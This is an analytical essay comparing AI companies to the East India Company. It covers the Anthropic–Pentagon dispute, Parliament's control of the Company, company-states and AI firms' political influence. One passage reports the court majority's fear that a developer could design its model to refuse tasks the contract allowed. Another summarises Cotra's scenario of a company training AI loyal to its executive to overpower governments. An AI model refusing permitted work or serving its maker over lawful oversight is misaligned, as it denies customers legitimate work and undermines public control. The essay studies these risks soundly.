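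The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes an ultimatum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026. He told them that the Pentagon had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it, and gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the label would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, while using the Act would treat it as essential to national security.

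Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon then applied the risk label under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In Washington, an appeals panel upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026). *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that this ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. By then the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers, according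 to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning in a brief that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

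The judges disagreed about how much power a developer has over a model once the military has it. Lin found that Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract. The company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it had nothing like Musk's ability to withhold coverage. The majority in Washington thought the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. If the majority is right, AI developers have a subtler power over their government customers, because they decide how the next version will behave.

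Dalrymple discusses the dispute up to the point where Anthropic sued, and acknowledges that it is awkward for the comparison. He says Parliament intervened in 1773 to restrain a corporation's violence, whereas the Trump administration intervened to remove a corporation's restraints. He also says the dispute proves that the American state keeps "the whip hand". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that firms are becoming sovereign, and fits better with the view reported in The Week that technology giants are becoming instruments of state power. But the state's punishment also had limits. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business, yet in November it held the largest initial public offering on record, as the Associated Press (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

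### Stanger's "AI Raj" and Marshall's nabobs

Allison Stanger's comparison focuses on speed. Her *Efficiency − or empire?* (February 2025) likened the Company's slow acquisition of government powers to the arrival of Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in federal agencies. "The AI Raj", published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists later that year, develops the idea. On her account, the Company took 165 years from its charter to start collecting taxes from some 20 million people. DOGE began with access to federal payment systems, and within weeks there were reports that its staff could alter government databases. In the passages reproduced in (Roughly) Daily's *I believe there are more instances of the abridgement of freedom*, Stanger expects private power to grow through algorithms that control what people read, infrastructure such as Starlink that owners can turn against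 its users, and cryptocurrency beyond public control.

Her history of the Company understates its use of force. She says the charter let it trade, negotiate and defend its interests, and "nothing more", but the charter also let it wage war. She also says its rise began in "commercial efficiency", although it won the right to collect Bengal's taxes through military victory.

DOGE is also an odd comparison to a private company, because Trump created it and Musk worked there as a government employee whose authority came from the president. He left after about four months, while the Company governed for most of a century after 1765. The effects of his staff's work may last longer than his job did, since nobody can be sure of recovering data once someone has copied it, but the episode is better described as a president lending public power to a businessman.

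Stanger makes a stronger point about oversight in an extract in The Jackpot's *The AI Raj*, where she observes that a congressional inquiry takes months or years, while a company can change its software overnight. She suggests Taiwan as a model. Thousands of citizens there have helped to form policy through Pol.is, an online tool for finding agreement. This approach might speed up consultation, but it would not by itself give a government the power to switch a satellite network back on.

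In late 2025 Josh Marshall, founder of the political news site Talking Points Memo, likened technology billionaires to the "nabobs", Company employees who came home from India with enormous fortunes. Many had gone out as clerks, traded on their own account and returned as soon as they could. The British aristocracy's wealth was mostly in land, but the nabobs had cash. They bought seats in Parliament and made it more expensive to live as a rich person, and many people feared that the government could not resist the influence of their money.

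This version avoids some of Dalrymple's difficulties because it requires only that a few people become rich enough to distort a political system, not that a technology firm raise an army or collect taxes. Musk's $290 million is a good example. This version also implies a different remedy. Parliament weakened the trade in seats in 1832, when it abolished dozens of tiny constituencies that a patron could control. The modern equivalent would be a law on campaign money, which would apply to oil or crypto fortunes as much as to AI ones.

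### How Parliament took control of the Company

Dalrymple's remedy is legislation, and he says Britain needed 85 years and three parliamentary interventions to make it work. Parliament made the first attempt with the Regulating Act of 1773, which accompanied the bailout. The act set up a governor-general in Bengal with a council of four, and a supreme court in Calcutta. It also required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about Indian government. Warren Hastings became the first governor-general, and the council soon split into factions.

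Ten years later Charles James Fox, then a leading minister, proposed to put the Company under commissioners chosen by Parliament. The Company campaigned against the bill, George III let it be known that he would regard any lord who voted for it as an enemy, and the House of Lords rejected it. William Pitt, whose government replaced Fox's, passed a milder law in 1784 that the Company could accept. A Board of Control made up of ministers supervised the Company's political and military affairs, while the directors kept charge of its trade and most of its appointments.

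Edmund Burke, who had helped write Fox's bill, then prosecuted Hastings. The Commons impeached Hastings in 1787 on charges that included extortion and corruption, and his trial before the Lords opened in February 1788. It lasted seven years and ended in acquittal on every charge, and the Company gave him a pension. A conviction would have punished Hastings but left the Company's powers unchanged. Dalrymple calls Hastings the Elon Musk of his day, but Hastings was a salaried official whose own council often opposed him.

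The 1784 Act, which Dalrymple does not mention, is the most instructive of these measures. It declared that schemes of conquest in India were repugnant to the nation's wishes. The Company still went on to conquer most of the subcontinent, under a board of ministers with the authority to stop it. Some governors-general went further than London wanted, but ministers seldom gave territory back. By 1858 the British state had been supervising the Company for over seventy years, so the Crown's takeover that year cannot be described simply as a government gaining control of a firm that had been beyond its reach.

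The transfer to the Crown in 1858 ended company rule, but for another 89 years Indians remained subjects of a government they had not chosen. Dalrymple concedes that their economic exploitation continued much as before. The company's shareholders had received a guaranteed dividend of 10.5% out of Indian revenues since 1833, and in 1874 the government bought them out at twice the face value of their stock. The history therefore shows that a state can take power from a company, but it gives much less support to the idea that the people the company harmed will benefit.

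Dalrymple's other success story has the same weakness. In 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the flotation of Ant Group, days after its co-founder Jack Ma had criticised them, and then fined Ma's other company, Alibaba, $2.75 billion. Xi Jinping's government plainly brought its technology firms under its control, but that does not mean Chinese citizens gained any control over them.

### American regulation in December 2026

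*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of them law, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. That is fairly close to the arrangement of 1784, when ministers read the Company's dispatches and left its owners in place. Nothing before Congress resembles the Company's nationalisation in 1858. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic was nearer to nationalisation, and he made it to loosen the restrictions on an AI model.

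Some states have acted before the federal government. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) notes that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and that New York will do so from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Such a fine is trivial for companies that plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to *Trump warns against robust regulations* (Bloomberg, November 2026). A strong federal law would therefore need either Trump to change his mind or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

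Americans have more ways to resist than Bengalis had. Dalrymple reports that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 major data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, and that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle a case brought by 47 states and other jurisdictions. Both happened without Congress acting first. But a worker in Kenya who labels violent text for an American company cannot vote in these states, just as a weaver in Bengal could not vote for the Parliament that supervised the East India Company.

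## Whether a modern company can be like a company that ruled

Hao, Dalrymple and Stanger emphasise different features of the East India Company, but all assume that a present-day business can resemble a body that governed millions of people. The Company held powers of government under a royal charter, used an army to extend them, and for two centuries had a legal monopoly that excluded other English traders. If those features defined the Company, a firm without them may be a poor match even if it is powerful and harmful.

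### Why company-states existed

The historian Joshua Ehrlich calls the Company a company-state, "a distinctive early modern entity". In Ehrlich and Venkat's interview he declines to call it "the Google of two centuries ago", but he thinks one part of its history applies to modern companies. When Warren Hastings took charge of Bengal in 1772, powerful people in Britain and India doubted that a trading company could rule a large population. Hastings tried to win them over by paying for scholarship, and until the 1850s the Company's defenders cited its support for learning as a reason to let it keep governing.

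Ehrlich thinks that the motive was largely political but that the promise still constrained the Company, because a body that justifies its power this way loses support when it visibly breaks its word. Critics who held the Company to its promises did better than those who denied that it could ever keep them. This suggests asking what OpenAI has done to benefit humanity rather than dismissing its mission as a cover story. But the method has limits. The debates Ehrlich describes were about scholarship and schooling, and the Company kept conquering and taxing during them.

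Rulers chartered such companies partly to avoid the cost of empire. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, add that rulers had little control over agents on the other side of the world, whom companies often managed better. Rulers who controlled their companies too tightly did badly. French kings promised investors control of their companies and then broke the promise, and the shares became so unattractive that nobles could buy them instead of paying a fine.

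After about 1750 the arrangement stopped working. Conquest left the companies with armies and large populations to pay for, and the Dutch East India Company was bankrupt by 1800. European states built professional civil services that could run distant territories directly. Governments chartered new companies for Africa and the Pacific in the late nineteenth century, but these either closed within a few years or kept operating at a loss.

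In *Outsourcing Empire*, Phillips and Sharman consider comparisons with modern multinationals a stretch, according to Asian Review of Books. The Independent Institute's review says they end the book by discussing a possible resurgence of corporate sovereignty. Both can be true, since a state could give companies powers of government again even if no multinational holds them now.

Their explanation also suggests a reply to the objection. Rulers relied on company-states because they could not do the work themselves, and governments today buy advanced AI from a few firms for much the same reason. If armies and tax offices came to depend on this AI, states would again lack abilities that companies had. But the US government is rich enough to hire its own researchers or take over a laboratory, while Elizabeth I had no comparable way to run trade with Asia.

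So far, proposals to give technology firms powers of government have been small. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a collection of short essays, describes a plan that Nevada's governor put forward in 2021. A technology company that bought 78 square miles of land and invested $1 billion could have set its own taxes and run its own courts and schools. The governor soon backed down because of public opposition. Elon Musk has pursued a company town, Starbase, around SpaceX's site in Texas. A town like that gets its powers from state law, which the state can change. The East India Company's right to tax Bengal, by contrast, came from the Mughal emperor, so Parliament could not be sure it was entitled to take that right away.

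### Power that the Company claimed as its own

The Company used this uncertainty to argue that its authority did not come from Britain. In *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022), the full study behind ProMarket's article, Swati Srivastava traced this change by counting, in the minutes of the Company's meetings from 1750 to 1775, how often its sovereign rights were on the directors' agenda. The count rose around peace agreements with the French and the Dutch, rose again after the Company won Bengal's taxes in 1765, and peaked in 1773, when Parliament imposed the Regulating Act. Srivastava argues that negotiating with other powers forced the Company to state what it owned and by what right, and so taught it to think of itself as a sovereign.

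The company also changed the wording of its petitions. In 1698 the directors defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances" against a rival company, but in 1772 they spoke only of rights. Hastings went further and argued that the rights he had exercised in Benares came from Mughal law, not from any British Act. At Hastings's trial, Edmund Burke called this claim "a monster" and said no country had ever meant to give away such power.

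The count is weaker evidence than Hastings's statement. A company that only wanted to protect its property would also have talked most about its rights in the year Parliament threatened them. Srivastava acknowledges that the directors were still appealing to their charter. In 1689, directors had already written of becoming "a nation in India", which fits Philip Stern's view that the Company had political ambitions from early on.

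An AI company that made the same claim would have to say it had a right to govern that no state had given it or could withdraw. Anthropic made no such claim when it refused the Pentagon's terms. It relied on its contract and then on American courts, as any supplier may. The people Atal and colleagues call "network-staters" come closer, because they want private communities that existing states would recognise diplomatically. But the term comes from a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, Balaji Srinivasan, and the best-known project, Praxis, has tried to buy Greenland rather than build AI.

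AI executives have also had some diplomatic recognition. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, writes in ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026) that leaders at the most recent G7 summit treated executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind like peers. He also says the executives were there by invitation.

### Power without an army

In 2021 the historian Brendan Mackie compared social media companies to company-states in *Social Media States*. He concedes that social media companies have no territory, flags, taxes or soldiers, but he makes the comparison because they control the places where people argue about politics and organise, and can watch and steer what happens there.

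Mackie's main example is the moderation of posts. A company can write a rulebook that its staff in Hyderabad and Dublin will apply in the same way, but any rule about what people may say will disadvantage some of them, and those people will accept it only if they think the company had the right to decide. Mackie would like users to elect representatives. Facebook let users vote directly on its policies, but the first vote, in 2009, drew 665,654 people, about 0.3% of its users, and the company dropped the system in 2012.

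The technology investor Matt Clifford doubted that the analogy helps. He argued in *TiB 176*, an issue of his newsletter, that the Company's power came from using violence on a large scale in a particular territory, whereas Facebook's came from its hold on public discussion across many countries. He also thought people overrate large companies, since governments act decisively when their essential interests are at stake. Andrew Woods made a similar argument in an essay for the Hoover Institution, saying that states have repeatedly brought very powerful corporations under control. Clifford allowed that Facebook might be harder to handle in one respect, because governments are not used to competing for control of information.

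Clifford is right about how the two kinds of power differ. The Company could use its army to tax people who had never chosen to deal with it, and Facebook has no such power. But Mackie's argument about legitimacy does not depend on violence, and it applies to AI companies too. When a company decides how its chatbot will answer questions about abortion or a war, it uses private rules to decide a matter of public importance.

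Hao also concedes that AI companies "are not engaged in the same overt violence and brutality" as earlier empires, in a passage that Amy Goodman read out on *Empire of AI*, a Democracy Now! broadcast from June 2025. Hao adds that AI companies, too, seize precious resources. In Bengal, however, the Company used violence to get resources from weavers as well as taxpayers. Without violence, an AI company can still take things from people who object by copying their work without asking, or by hiring people too poor to turn down bad terms. Both give serious grounds for complaint, but copyright and labour law can deal with them without any theory of empire.

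One possible reply is that AI companies now help states use force. Mukunda mentions reports that Anthropic's systems played a part in the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. But in 1600 Elizabeth I allowed a company to wage war, whereas today the state decides whom to fight and companies supply the tools.

The historian Quinn Slobodian adds in The Ideas Letter that people under colonial rule could hardly miss it, while most people do not notice a company harvesting their data. He also notes that more than half of Americans have money in large technology companies, often through a pension, so many of the people whose data the companies use share in the profits. The East India Company's dividends went mostly to investors in Britain, not to the Bengalis who paid its taxes. Slobodian's point about shared profits does not apply to a Kenyan annotator with no such pension.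 He concludes that calling these firms empires adds little to the analysis, but accepts that the word can rouse people to act.

### Whether an AI company could overpower a government

These objections concern AI companies as they are now. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, is more worried about what one of them could become. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) notes that the leading companies are only a few months apart. A lead of that size matters little while progress is steady. But if AI takes over AI research and makes it enormously faster, the same lead could put one company so far ahead that neither governments nor rival companies could defend themselves against its systems.

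The leader could then gain power in either of two ways. It could train its AI to be loyal to the chief executive and then sell it to the police and the armed forces, which would come to rely on it completely. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

Cotra does not mention the East India Company, which would be a weak precedent for her argument. Phillips and Sharman deny that military superiority drove Europe's early expansion, and the Company spent a century and a half in Asia before it ruled a large territory. It gained power in Bengal partly by conspiring with the nawab's commander, whereas the company Cotra describes would need no local allies.

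Loyalty is a closer parallel. Mukunda notes that the Company's soldiers swore their oath to the Company, not to the Crown. Cotra fears something similar from AI that obeys its maker before the government. Many of the Company's soldiers rebelled in 1857, but AI trained to be loyal to its maker might never do so. Cotra therefore wants the law to require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. She would also make companies sell any model they use internally, and have a third party check compliance with both rules.

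As she says, her argument depends on how suddenly AI research accelerates. If the change takes years, rivals can catch up and governments have time to respond. One commenter on the essay thought it much more likely that governments would nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, which would concentrate power in governments instead. Britain nationalised the Company's government of India, but only after a century of Company rule.

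### Monopoly and competition

The Company's charter protected it from competition at home. In the early 1680s it had the Admiralty stop a ship belonging to Thomas Sandys, a merchant who planned to trade in the East without its permission, and the court sided with the Company. No law gives OpenAI the exclusive right to make chatbots. Cotra says that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Even the Pentagon needed only about seven months to move most of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

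Customers can also leave the American companies altogether. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek release open-weight models, which customers can download and run on their own computers. The developer cannot switch off a copy that a customer already has. But switching becomes much harder once a business has built its products around a model. Governments could also narrow the choice. If the United States barred Chinese models from federal contract work, for example, American companies would face less competition.

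Predictions about which companies people can leave have often been wrong. Mackie wrote in 2021 that newcomers like TikTok could attract only niche audiences. That same year, TikTok announced that it had passed a billion monthly users.

Still, competition is a weaker objection than it appears. The Company's monopoly applied only to English subjects, and the Company always had Dutch, French or Asian rivals. Parliament opened the India trade to other British merchants in 1813, yet the Company annexed the Punjab in 1849. Its power over Indians did not depend on being the only trader. Competition between AI companies also mainly benefits their customers. An illustrator whose pictures went into a training set gains nothing by switching from ChatGPT to Claude, and neither does someone who lives beside a data centre.

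Mukunda goes further, arguing that rivalry could intensify the struggle for power because the companies would compete with each other as well as with the state. His example is the 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where AI billionaires spent more than $29 million and companies or their executives backed different candidates. The winner had co-sponsored an AI safety bill that the industry opposed. Mukunda thinks the spending will frighten other politicians anyway. It may, but the race is better evidence that a divided industry can spend heavily and fail to get its way.

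He is less convincing when he says the companies' valuations make sense only if one of them becomes a monopoly. Several companies can earn large profits in the same market if it is big enough, as they do in cloud computing.

### The features compared

The table compares the Company in the early nineteenth century with AI companies in December 2026. "Present" means AI companies clearly have the feature, even if in a different form, and "partial" means they have a weaker version of it.

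| Feature | East India Company | AI companies | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | A grant of trading rights and powers of government | Ordinary company registration | Absent |
| Territory | Much of India | Sites under the law of a state | Absent |
| Army | Nearly 200,000 soldiers in 1803 | No soldiers, but sales to armed forces | Absent |
| Taxation | Taxes from Bengal and later conquests | Income from customers and investors | Absent |
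| Monopoly | A legal monopoly of British trade with India until 1813 | A few leading firms, with no legal monopoly | Partial |
| Influence at home | Shareholders and allies in Parliament | Lobbying, campaign money and access to leaders | Present |
| Dependence on the state | Charter renewals, loans and military help | Contracts, permits and favourable rules | Present |

Although SpaceX also has a large AI business, Starbase does not justify "partial" for territory. Running a town under Texas law gives a company much less power than ruling a province, and most AI companies do not run even a town.

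Mukunda says that in the 1770s almost one MP in four either owned Company shares or took money from it. Dalrymple's figure is much higher, at 40% for shareholders alone. Either figure would be a large bloc of votes, so the mark for influence does not depend on the exact number.

Dependence on the state is the hardest feature to interpret, because it can make a company either stronger or weaker. In Atal and colleagues' collection, Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler argue that competition with China is drawing technology firms into the American government's national security plans. Firms that cooperate can win subsidies and defence contracts, but they must also accept the government's demands. The East India Company faced demands from London too, but it had revenue from Indian taxes while it disputed them.
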